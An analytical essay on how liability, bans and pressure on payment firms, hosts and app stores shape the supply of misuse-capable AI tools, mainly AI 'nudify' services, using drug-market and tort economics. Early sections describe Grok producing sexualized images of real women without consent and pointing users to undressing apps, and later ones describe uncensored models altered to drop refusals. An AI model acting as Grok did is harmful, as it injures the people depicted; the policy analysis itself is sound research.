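# How liability and prohibition shape the supply of misuse-capable AI tools

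## What misuse-capable AI tools are and how the law can reach their suppliers

A misuse-capable AI tool is an AI model or service that will do harmful tasks, such as writing scam messages, helping someone break into a computer network or making a fake nude from an ordinary photograph. Some suppliers build their tools for such uses, while others sell general-purpose products with weak or missing safeguards. Safeguards make a tool refuse, block or detect harmful use, and they include filters, account monitoring, identity checks and training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Lawmakers, state attorneys general and victims now press suppliers through statutes and lawsuits. That pressure might shrink the supply of such tools, or it might mainly move users from lawful companies to anonymous sellers and free downloads.

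One example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which has its own account on the social network X. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, any user could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to undress her, and see the result in the same public thread. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok went on to make at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. British ministers warned that X could be heavily fined or blocked, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026). On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still made images for free (Fortune, 2026). On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would stop editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing,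 even for subscribers. The Washington Times (2026) noted that the restriction did not yet seem to work.

In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (2026), a British research group, counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January, and requests then fell steeply, to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The institute thought that Grok had stopped complying, but Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, found that it was still making sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. They sampled two million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March, and about 3% of the roughly 50,000 in which Grok made an image had produced such a picture. Their result deserves more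 weight on this point because they examined the pictures, while the institute searched for the wording of requests. Many of the edits they found were also small changes, such as a tighter outfit or a different pose, that a search for undressing commands could easily miss.

Displacement, the movement of users or sellers to another source after one closes or tightens, is plausible in the Grok case, but nobody has measured it. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, documents X users asking Grok which app was best for undressing people, and Grok replying with the names of services and links to them. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted a tool or wanted to advertise one. It is reasonable to suspect advertising, since a network of about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, was promoting a single such service on X in the same months.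 Traffic figures do not settle whether users moved to other services. Indicator, a publication that tracks online deception, counted over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, before the restrictions. The institute's average of 40 million a month, from December to March, can't be compared with that figure because it counts unique visitors rather than visits and covers 181 sites.

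### The chain of supply

Every misuse-capable tool starts from a base model, a large general-purpose system trained on huge collections of text or images. Training is expensive, so relatively few organisations do it, and most of them are companies with a registered address, staff and investors. xAI, Google and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own computers, while the developers of the image models Stable Diffusion and Flux have published theirs for download.

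A company that keeps its model private offers it as a hosted service, through a chat window, an app or an API. Each request passes through the company's machines, so the company can refuse it, record it or close the account. It can also change the rules for all users at once. But users may be able to reach the same model in several ways. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that after the January paywall on the Grok account, free users still had the Grok website, the mobile app and X's own interface.

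A wrapper is a service that resells access to someone else's model under a new name and interface. The seller may add little more than a payment page, a brand and some standing instructions to the model. The company upstream can cut off a wrapper that runs on its hosted service, but nobody upstream can cut off one that runs a downloaded model on a rented server. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of model a wrapper uses, and Ding and colleagues knew of no study that traced AI undressing apps back to the models behind them.

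Altered versions of published AI models often come from hobbyists who modify them under pseudonyms and share the files for free. These hobbyists may have no business to sue or revenue to seize. The site that hosts a file is usually easier to find than the person who made it.

At the end of the chain stands the app that an ordinary person uses. The clearest examples are nudifiers, apps or sites that use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. They have money. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group whose 2026 count Ding and colleagues cite, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue between them. (Not all of that reflects abuse, since an app can have the function without selling itself on it.)

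Suppliers are often hard to identify. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 80% of the 181 nudifier websites it studied had hidden registration details. None of the 14 companies it traced was based in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. The operator of one high-traffic site had registered in England, partly at a residential address in Norwich, and also in Belize, while its terms of service invoked Estonian law. One entity collected customers' payments and another provided the service. There are also fewer sellers than sites. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, the institute found at least 12 groups under common operation.

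### Open-weight and uncensored models

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns a request into text or a picture. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's control. Researchers, small companies and people who want privacy have good reasons to use one. But the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so they do not apply to a downloaded copy. The copy keeps only the behavior the model learned in training, and its new owner can change that too. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Image models are often altered with a small add-on file, made from a handful of photographs, that lets the model reproduce one person's face or body.

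Nobody can recall a published file, because each download is a complete working copy that needs no contact with the developer, never expires and can itself be copied. Deleting the download page removes one source for new users but does not affect existing copies. In April 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a rival site, according to reporting by the news outlet 404 Media that Ding and colleagues recount. The ban may still have had an effect, since it removed the models from the site where people usually found them, and 404 Media called it a major blow to makers of such images.

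### Three legal levers

Liability is a supplier's legal duty to pay for harm that its product causes or enables. Under a 2025 Arkansas law, for example, the state's attorney general may sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the company lacked reasonable safeguards. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies under existing consumer law, alleging that they misled the public about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Neither case has been decided. If Oregon's argument succeeds, weak safeguards would expose a company to liability even if it had promised nothing about them.

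Liability strongly affects suppliers that can pay damages, such as base-model developers and large hosted services. It has very little effect on sellers that have few assets or whose owners can't be found, which lawyers call judgment-proof.

Prohibition bans the supply of a product outright, backed by fines, seizure or criminal penalties. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, under which anyone who owns or controls a website, application or other service must not let users nudify images with it, or do it for them. Ding and colleagues read the text as covering apps and sites but not the underlying models. Tennessee's 2025 law makes it an offence to produce or distribute technology designed for making unlawful sexual material. Tennessee's test is what a tool was designed for, while Arkansas's is what somebody did with it, so an undressing app that no one had yet used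 might break only the Tennessee law.

A ban can in principle reach every link in the supply chain, including a hobbyist who uploads a file, but only where the state has jurisdiction and can identify the supplier. It must also survive in court. Rochefort's *xAI attaque en justice l'État qui veut empêcher Grok de dénuder* (2026) reported in July that xAI had sued on free-speech grounds to stop a state ban. By October, xAI had blocked the Minnesota law before it took effect, according to gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026).

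Governments can also put pressure on intermediaries, the firms a supplier depends on, such as payment processors, web hosts, app stores, search engines and model-sharing sites. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to the large search engines, asking them to steer users away from undressing tools, and to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms, asking them to drop the sellers. Such letters are not binding, but they put a company on notice, and it may have little to gain from keeping such a customer. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple, which directly controls xAI's access to customers through the App Store, had threatened to remove Grok from it.

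The law can best reach anonymous sellers through intermediaries. Cloudflare protects or delivers 104 of the 181 nudifier sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed, and Vercel serves 28. The institute saw no sign that either company knew it was serving them. Because the sites use standard web technology, their operators can quickly move to a new provider, so the institute expects one-off takedowns to achieve little without coordination. Payment controls are also limited, because some sites show what looks like an ordinary card checkout but settle the sale in cryptocurrency, avoiding the bank's usual checks.

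Most existing law uses none of these levers against toolmakers. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that only five named technology companies or tools. The rest punish the people who make, request or spread the images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours but does not regulate the tool that generated it. The table shows roughly how far each lever could reach if legislators used it.

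| Link in the chain | Usual supplier | Liability | Prohibition | Pressure on intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private base model, hosted service | Large named company | Strong | Strong | Moderate, mainly through app stores |
| Open-weight base model | Named company or laboratory | Possible, but old copies remain | New releases only | Weak once the file is out |
| Wrapper | Small firm, sometimes anonymous | Weak if the seller hides | Depends on the country | Strong through hosts, payment firms and the upstream provider |
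| Altered download | Pseudonymous hobbyist | Very weak | Weak | Moderate, through model-sharing sites |
| End-user app | Small firm with opaque ownership | Weak | Depends on the country | Strong, through app stores, search, hosts and payment firms |

### Quality, usability and availability

The question of whether a law "works" on such tools combines three outcomes that can change independently: quality, usability and availability. Quality is what the tool can do. DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app, could not process pictures of men because its developer had trained it only on women, while some current services advertise full-length videos made from a written script. Usability is how much skill and effort the tool requires. Availability is its price and how easily a person can find it.

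Nudifiers are widely available. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found services that give away one to five images and then charge as little as $1 a picture, and a quarter of visits to the top ten sites came from ordinary search results. Intermediaries can make nudifiers harder to find without changing the tools. In March 2026 the institute easily found them in Apple's and Google's app stores, but by June the same search terms no longer returned them.

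Usability has probably changed more than the other two, and the Grok case shows how. According to Fontana and colleagues, making and spreading a fake nude took four steps before Grok: find a capable tool, get a photograph of the victim, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere. On X, one public reply combined all four steps. A company that withdraws that feature restores those steps, even if every other tool remains on sale. Each step is small, but a person acting on impulse, or one unwilling to install software or give card details to an unknown site, may stop at any of them.

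A tool can therefore stay available but become much harder to use. If regulators closed every hosted service and nudifier site, the open-weight models would still be free, and a determined person could still get one within an hour. But that person would also need a suitable computer, some software, the right altered version of the model and the patience to learn how to use them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that many requests go unanswered on the image board 4chan, where people post photographs of women and ask others to undress them. Many people who want such images evidently cannot make them. Some do learn to, since 71 of the 172 named users who posted generated images had started in another role, such as asking for them. Named users may be more motivated than 4chan's anonymous majority, so the share among everyone else could well be lower.

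Technical skill matters less where people can buy a tool that replaces it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, notes that people with no technical expertise can now make an explicit fake from a single photograph. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue believes that nudifiers typically run on open models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which anyone can download for free. If that is right, customers of nudifier sites are paying mostly for convenience. Closing the sites would remove that convenience for people who cannot manage the download, as long as no replacement site appeared.

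## Economic models of prohibited markets

Most economic work on banned goods concerns illegal drugs. In the basic model, a ban raises sellers' costs because they want extra money for risking prison or the loss of their goods, so the price goes up and some customers buy less or stop buying. Economists disagree about quality, with one theory implying that bans make goods stronger and another that bans make them worse. Both theories rest on features of drugs or used cars that software may not share, so each needs checking before it is applied to misuse-capable AI tools. Such models can show the direction of a ban's effects on price, quality and use under stated assumptions, but the size of those effects has to be measured.

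### The price of an illegal good

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, model drug dealing as a competitive industry that anyone can enter, where every unit costs the same to supply. Let c be the cost of supplying one unit if it were legal, p the probability that the police seize it, and F the penalty for each seized unit, with time in prison converted into money. The seller pays c for every unit. A share 1 − p gets through and earns the price P, while a share p earns nothing and brings the penalty F. The average profit per unit is therefore

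(1 − p)P − c − pF

If this were above zero, new sellers would enter and undercut the old ones. If it were below zero, some would quit. In the long run it settles at zero, which gives

P = (c + pF) / (1 − p)

Suppose that a unit costs c = 10 to supply, the police seize it with probability p = 0.2, and the seller pays a penalty of F = 50 for each seizure. The price is then (10 + 10) / 0.8 = 25, compared with 10 in a legal market. The extra 15 is the risk premium, which compensates the seller for the risk of seizure and punishment. The police seize one unit for every four that reach a customer, so each sale has to cover a quarter of the cost of a lost unit (2.5) and a quarter of a penalty (12.5).

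The average seller only breaks even despite the premium. A unit that gets through earns 15 more than it cost, and a seized unit loses 60, so the gains from four successes offset one seizure. But a seller who is never caught keeps the 15 on every unit. Becker and colleagues point out that harsher penalties therefore raise the profits of those who escape them.

The full model also lets sellers spend money on hiding. If an extra 2 per unit halved the chance of seizure to 0.1, the price would be (12 + 5) / 0.9, or about 18.9, and sellers who did not hide would lose their customers to those who did. Hiding therefore offsets part of the effect of any penalty. It also raises other costs, because an illegal business can't enforce contracts in court and often has to use slower methods that attract less notice.

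"Risks and Prices" (Reuter and Kleiman 1986) argued that drug dealers want pay for the danger of prison or violence, just as miners and deep-sea divers want pay for dangerous work. "How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices" (Caulkins and Reuter 2010) restates the argument and likens enforcement to a tax. If the police consistently seize a third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that people use, and pass on the cost. The paper estimates that compensation for the risk of prison made up 24% of the cost of cocaine in 1990 and compensation for the risk of violence another 33%, while the drug's price in Colombia accounted for about 1%.

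The formula compares two markets in equilibrium, so it estimates the effect of a ban better than the effect of each extra arrest. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) accept that prohibition raises drug prices a great deal but find little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further.

### Elasticity and total spending

How much a higher price reduces use depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic when this figure is between 0 and −1, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. For small changes, the percentage change in total spending is roughly the percentage change in price times one plus the elasticity. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 5% and raises spending by about 5%. With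 an elasticity of −1.5, it cuts purchases by about 15% and lowers spending by about 5%.

The rise from 10 to 25 is too big for that shortcut, but the pattern is the same. If a market sold 1,000 units at 10, spending was 10,000. If the elasticity is −0.5 at every price, sales fall to about 632 units and spending rises to about 15,800. If it is −1.5, sales fall to about 253 units and spending falls to about 6,300.

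In a competitive market with no profits, whatever customers spend goes into supplying the good. Becker and colleagues conclude that when demand is inelastic, a crackdown draws more labour and money into the illegal trade even as people use less of the product. They put the elasticity of demand for drugs at about −0.5, but warn that estimates vary widely and data on illegal sales are scarce. They calculate that at this elasticity, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm drug use does to society is more than twice its value to users. The result is sensitive to the elasticity, so applying it to another illegal good would require a separate estimate.

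They also show that a tax on legal sales, with punishment only for sellers who evade it, can cut consumption by more than a ban. Taxed sellers can slightly undercut illegal ones, so few people sell illegally and the state spends little on policing. But this works only if a lawful product satisfies the same customers. A lawful chatbot with few restrictions might win over someone who merely dislikes being lectured, but not someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, because no lawful service can provide one.

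### The iron law of prohibition

In a 1986 essay about crack, Richard Cowan, who later directed a group campaigning for legal marijuana, coined the phrase "iron law" for the claim that tougher enforcement makes drugs more potent. The economist Mark Thornton had worked out the reasoning in a graduate paper. On Mises Wire, a libertarian site, he describes it as a simple application of the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a cheap and an expensive version of a product makes the expensive one relatively cheaper.

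Suppose that a weak drug costs 2 a unit, and a strong one with three times as much of the active ingredient costs 6. The two are equally good value. If a ban adds 4 to the price of each unit, the prices become 6 and 10, and the same amount of the ingredient costs 6 in the weak form but about 3.3 in the strong one. Buyers then have good reason to switch to the strong drug. In a review of Thornton's *The Economics of Prohibition*, Henderson explains this with the saying that one might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb. Sellers also have a reason to prefer strong goods, because a compact package is easier to hide.

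This result depends on the ban adding the same cost to both versions. If the ban tripled both prices, to 6 and 18, the strong drug would still cost three times as much as the weak one, and buyers would have no new reason to switch. The price formula contains both kinds of cost. Seizure raises prices in proportion, because a seller loses more when an expensive unit is seized, while a penalty based on weight adds the same amount to both prices. A penalty based on value or potency would weaken or remove the iron law.

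Drug researchers disagree about how much the iron law of prohibition explains. In Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023), the Stanford psychiatry professor Keith Humphreys objects that cannabis has also grown stronger where it is legal, and says that sellers raise potency because it makes money. The drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins notes that much of the fentanyl entering the United States comes in pills that contain less than 2% of the drug. If traffickers cared so much about bulk, he argues, they would press the pills after crossing the border. Peter Reuter dislikes the term "iron law" but thinks it describes something real in simplified form. The arithmetic is sound, but the law applies only where bulk makes up a large part of a seller's risk, and Caulkins's example suggests that this isn't always true even of drugs.

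### Adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when bad products drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart before paying. The standard model comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), whose title uses a slang term for bad used cars. In the model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners will sell at any price at or above their car's quality, and buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality. If everyone could see the quality, each car could sell at a price that suited both sides.

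Suppose that only the owner knows how good the car is. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. Average quality is then 0.5, so buyers will pay no more than 0.75. At that price, owners withdraw the better cars, average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay no more than 0.56. Whatever the asking price, buyers will pay at most three-quarters of it, so no cars are sold. Akerlof counts this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

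In lawful markets, warranties, refunds and courts help protect buyers who cannot judge quality before paying, but an illegal seller cannot offer these protections in the usual way. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio apply Akerlof's model of this problem to the chat channels where criminals advertised stolen card numbers and hacking tools. They think software is an especially bad case because a buyer cannot judge a program before paying for it, and some of the password-stealing kits on sale contained hidden code that sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author. A seller with a reputation for cheating could return under a new nickname.

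"Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver" uses a hypothetical calculation to show how many of the stolen card numbers on sale could be worthless. If a working number is worth 35 dollars to a criminal, numbers sell for 3.50 dollars, and buyers insist on doubling their money, then four out of five numbers on offer must be worthless. These figures are only illustrative, since none of the studies reviewed in the paper had observed a completed sale. The paper also predicts that capable criminals will leave such channels and deal with partners they already trust. If so, the tools on open sale give a poor idea of what skilled groups use.

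Some illegal markets have found substitutes for courts. In *Then and Now*, Allodi, Corradin and Massacci compared Carders.de, a failed German forum whose database leaked in 2010, with a Russian-language hacking forum that they infiltrated and call HackMarket. On Carders.de, members banned for cheating had reputation scores no lower than those of ordinary members and attracted just as many offers to trade. HackMarket held trials in which accusers had to submit evidence, the accused had seven days to reply, and moderators banned or publicly listed the losers. One dispute over $2,800 lasted 29 days.

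The evidence includes the complete records of Carders.de but only a selection of documents from HackMarket, so the contrast is suggestive. It is still enough to show that a market without courts does not always fill up with junk. It also suggests that closing a forum could lower quality even if the same sellers reappear elsewhere the next day, because their customers would have lost the records they used to decide whom to trust.

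The two theories of quality can both be true, because the iron law concerns the strength of what sellers choose to supply, while adverse selection concerns whether buyers get what they paid for. In his 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Thornton himself expects banned drugs to become stronger on average and more variable, with unknown substances mixed in.

### What changes when the good is software

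Copying a file costs almost nothing, using it does not consume it, and its maker may give it away. These facts matter much less for a hosted service than for a downloadable tool.

A hosted service resembles an ordinary illegal business. Each picture or message takes some computing power, and the operator has to stay online, attract customers and collect their money for as long as the business runs. A payment firm, a web host or the police can interfere at any time. The price formula therefore fits fairly well if the unit is one customer's monthly subscription. If serving a customer costs 10 a month, and the operator has a one-in-five chance of losing the month's payments and incurring a penalty of 50 per customer, the formula gives a subscription price of 25.

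The way a court sets the penalty is important here. A flat fine of 50,000 is 50 each for a service with 1,000 customers but only 0.50 each for one with 100,000. In the larger service the formula gives a price of about 12.6 instead of 25. A fine for each image or victim grows with the business and keeps its effect. (Large services are also easier to notice, which may raise p.)

Prohibition raises drug prices because suppliers charge more to cover their legal risk, but this effect almost disappears for downloadable AI models. A person who uploads an altered model takes the legal risk once, however many people copy it. If that person faces a 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty, the expected cost is $5,000, or five cents per copy over 100,000 downloads. Most hobbyists charge nothing anyway, so the risk doesn't lead to a higher price. A supplier can replace a seized copy for free, while a trafficker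 must pay to replace seized drugs. Drug users also pay the higher price with every purchase, whereas a user needs to download a model only once.

Legal risk can still deter people from uploading altered models, but it takes only one person to publish a file. If 100 people could each upload an altered model, and the law independently deterred each of them with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one would upload it would still be more than 99%. If five companies could train the underlying model and faced the same deterrence, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 23%. These numbers are invented, and real decisions to publish are not independent, but the example shows why a law might prevent the release of a new base model yet fail to stop people from altering an old one.

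Caulkins and Reuter discuss how a cost imposed early in the drug supply chain affects the final price. Suppose that heroin costs 50,000 dollars a kilogram at the border and 500,000 on the street, and that better policing raises the border price by 25,000. If dealers simply pass on the increase, the street price rises by about 5%. If their other costs grow with the value of the drug, for example because theft becomes more expensive, it could rise by 50%. Evidence from drug markets is mixed. A nudifier that runs on a free model seems closer to the first case, since hardly any of its costs depend on what the model is worth. Legal costs that fall on the model's original developer would then barely affect the price of a fake nude, while higher payment or hosting costs would raise it directly.

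Becker and colleagues define the full price of a drug as its money price plus whatever trouble or punishment the law imposes on the buyer. Removing free files from well-known sites therefore raises their full price by making them more trouble to get, even though their money price stays at zero.

The choice between a hosted service and a download shows how the two costs interact. Imagine three customers of a service whose price rises from 10 to 25 after a crackdown:

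- One values the service at 20 and would find a download about as unpleasant as paying 15. This customer switches to the download.
- Another also values it at 20 but has no suitable computer, so that a download would be as bad as paying 40. This customer gives up.
- The last values it at 60 and also sees a download as costing 40. This customer stays and pays the 25.

A hosted seller can add a risk premium only up to what customers would pay to avoid the trouble of using a free download. Because the free download exists, demand for the paid service is probably elastic, at least among people who can use the download. A crackdown would then reduce sellers' total income, not raise it as in the drug model. If downloads become easier to use, more people will switch to them.

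The iron law fits software badly because a more capable model is no easier to conceal than a weak one, and a service that does more will probably attract more attention. There may be a small effect among hosted sellers if the legal risk adds the same amount to the price of each account. A basic subscription at 2 and a premium one at 6 would again become 6 and 10, and sellers might stop offering the basic one. But people who download free models will pick the best one their computer can run, whether or not there is a ban. The quality of those models depends mainly on what open-weight developers have released. A user who leaves a service with strong safeguards for an uncensored model may get a tool that is less capable in general but more likely to comply with harmful requests.

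Adverse selection fits much better, but mostly for paid tools. Someone who sends cryptocurrency to a stranger for a secret hacking program can't inspect it beforehand and has nobody to complain to, and some sellers of criminal chatbots have been frauds. If lawful companies leave the market, the remaining paid sellers will be those with the least reputation to lose. The free images on nudifier sites let customers judge quality before paying, but customers still can't tell what the site will do with their card details or the photographs they upload. Free downloads also limit how bad paid tools can get, but only for buyers who can run them, since those buyers have no reason to pay for something worse.

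### A test for net harm

Closing a service can reduce the number of users and still increase total harm. The diversion ratio, d, is the share of users who find another source after losing one. Let r be the harm each of those users does after switching, divided by the harm they did before. If a service closes completely and all its users had been doing equal harm, the new total is d × r times the old one, so harm falls only if d × r is below 1.

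If r = 1.5, people who move do 50% more harm than before, perhaps because the new tool has no monitoring. Total harm then falls by 40% if 40% of users move (d = 0.4), but rises by 20% if 80% move (d = 0.8). It is unchanged when d = 1 / r, or about 0.67. A closure that sends every user elsewhere could still reduce harm if the other tools are so much less useful for misuse that r is below 1, and a closure that stops most people will reduce harm unless r is very high.

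The models give some idea of what changes d and r. Higher prices for hosted services and greater difficulty in getting downloads both lower d. Fraud by sellers lowers d when buyers give up after losing their money, and lowers r when the tools they get do not work. Uncensored models raise r for tasks the old service would have refused. For people who moved from Grok to a private nudifier, r could well be below 1, because the nudifier does not also post the fake publicly.

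One weakness of the test is that the people most willing to search for a replacement may be those who were doing the most damage. If the 40% who divert had caused 80% of the original harm, and each then does 1.5 times as much as before, total harm rises to 1.2 times its original level, even though d × r is only 0.6. So d should be the share of harm that moves, which is harder to measure than the share of people.

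The test also ignores people who had not started yet. Suppose a service would have gained 50% more users had it stayed open, each as harmful as the existing ones. Without the closure, total harm would have risen from 1 to 1.5. With it, existing users produce 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If only a fifth of the would-be newcomers find another tool, they add 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.15, for a total of 1.35. The closure therefore reduces harm by 10% compared with doing nothing, whereas the simple test gave a 20% increase. Caulkins and Reuter similarly conclude that drug enforcement is probably better at stopping a mass market from forming than at shrinking an existing one, though they admit that this is hard to test because nobody can observe the markets that never formed. Publicity about a ban could, however, bring in people who had never heard of such tools.

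When a supplier restricts a tool without closing it, as xAI did with Grok, total harm also depends on the users who stay. Suppose that half the users stay and behave as before, while the other half leave, with d = 0.8 and r = 1.5 among them. Total harm is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1 times its original level. If the new safeguards also halve the harm done by those who stay, the total is 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 times the original level.

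## Economic models of supplier liability

Liability, unlike a ban, costs a supplier money only when someone is harmed, so a firm can reduce what it pays by making its product safer or by selling less of it. Economists therefore judge a liability rule by how it affects the care suppliers take and the amount they supply.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for every harm its product causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Most accident law uses negligence, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules using the sum x + p(x)h, where x is what a firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. Society does best when this sum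 is as small as possible.

Suppose a company runs an image generator with a 1% chance each year of enabling $10 million of harm, perhaps through a wave of blackmail with fake nudes. A safeguard costing $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $100,000 to $20,000 a year, so the safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs. Under strict liability, the company can expect to pay $70,000 a year with the safeguard (its cost plus the remaining expected harm) and $100,000 without it. Under negligence, it pays $50,000 with the safeguard, because a careful firm isn't liable for the remaining harm, and can expect to pay $100,000 without it. The company therefore installs the safeguard under either rule.

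Strict liability can reduce supply more than negligence does. Suppose a service earns $60,000 a year before safety and liability costs, which total $50,000 under negligence and $70,000 under strict liability. The company makes $10,000 under negligence and keeps the service open, but would lose $10,000 under strict liability and closes it. Shavell shows that, in general, both rules can produce the right amount of care, but negligence allows too much of the activity because victims bear the harm that remains after reasonable care. This excess is largest for products that stay dangerous even with good safeguards.

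Negligence is harder for courts to apply than strict liability, because they must decide how much care was reasonable and how much the firm took. A court can check whether a company ran a filter on its image generator, but it would struggle to judge whether engineers had tuned the filter well. Strict liability gives the company a reason to get such hard-to-check details right, because the company pays for the harm no matter how much care it took.

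Both rules depend on victims suing. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. In his example, a victim who loses 100 doesn't sue because a lawsuit would cost 200, even though the threat of a suit would have led the injurer to spend 1 to prevent nearly all such harm. Someone who loses a few hundred dollars to an AI-written scam faces a similar problem, and may not know which tool the scammer used. Suits by state attorneys general can partly fill this gap.

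### The judgment-proof problem

The company in the example responds to liability because it could lose the full $10 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes what happens when a company has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. If the operator of the image generator has only $1 million, the safeguard cuts its expected loss from 1% to 0.2% of $1 million. That saves it $8,000, so it will not spend $50,000 on the safeguard.

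| Expected yearly cost to the supplier | No safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent company, strict liability | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Solvent company, negligence | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Operator with $1 million, strict liability | $10,000 | $52,000 |
| Operator with $1 million, negligence | $10,000 | $50,000 |

Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because an operator who takes care avoids liability entirely instead of just reducing the risk of it. In the example, an operator needs more than $6.25 million in assets for the safeguard to be worth its cost under strict liability, but only $5 million under negligence.

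Operators with few assets also enter dangerous businesses too readily. Under strict liability, the solvent company needs to earn $70,000 a year before these costs to stay open, while the small operator needs only $10,000. A service that earns $40,000 will therefore attract only people who can't pay for the harm it does. If each supplier had 10,000 customers, liability would add $7 a customer to the solvent company's costs and $1 to the operator's. Liability may move supply towards sellers with too few assets to pay full damages.

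The harm from such a move depends on what the solvent company would have done without the threat of lawsuits. If it would have run the service with no safeguard, its exit makes nothing worse, even if every customer goes to the small operator. If it would have installed the safeguard anyway to protect its reputation, expected harm rises from $20,000 to $100,000 when every customer moves. In the net-harm test, r is then 5, so the exit reduces harm only if less than a fifth of the harmful use moves to the small operator.

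Few people will leave a well-known company for an anonymous website to save $6 a year. Lawful customers have good reasons to stay with a firm they trust, and large firms often have better models. Customers who want what the safeguard blocks are more likely to switch, and they would have a reason to do so even if both services cost the same.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should distinguish sellers who cannot pay from sellers who have money but are hard to find. If victims can trace a rich operator only one time in ten, the safeguard saves that operator a tenth of $80,000, or $8,000, the same amount it saves the poor operator. Courts could restore the rich operator's incentive by awarding ten times the damages, but this would not affect the poor operator, who already stands to lose everything. Many nudifier sites may be both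 hard to trace and unable to pay.

Shavell discusses several remedies, including requiring suppliers to buy insurance. If the insurer could check whether the small operator had installed the safeguard, it would charge about $20,000 a year with the safeguard and $100,000 without it, so the operator would install it. If the insurer could not check, it would charge the same premium either way, and the operator would have even less reason to take care than without insurance. A government could also require suppliers to hold minimum assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such rules can keep out people with few assets who ought to be in the business. In AI, these could include careful start-ups. The threat of prison can deter people who have no money. All these measures require the state to find the operator, which is the main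 difficulty with offshore sites.

### Who should pay when a customer does the harm

Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a richer party that has some control over the injurer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. That may well be the company for a hosted AI service, but for an open-weight model it may be the hobbyist who removes the safeguards, and hobbyists are usually judgment-proof. Shavell points out that Calabresi's idea works neatly only if one party could prevent the accident alone, whereas scams and fake nudes usually depend on both the supplier's safeguards and the user's choices.

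Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, model a product such as a gun, whose buyer may injure a bystander. If buyers can pay for the harm they do, the law should hold only them liable. They will then use the product carefully and pay extra for safety features, which gives manufacturers enough reason to provide them. If buyers cannot pay in full, manufacturers will sell them too many cheap, dangerous products. When all buyers are alike, the best rule is for the buyer to pay as much as possible and the manufacturer to pay the rest. The price then includes the cost of the harm, and the manufacturer has a reason to make the product safer.

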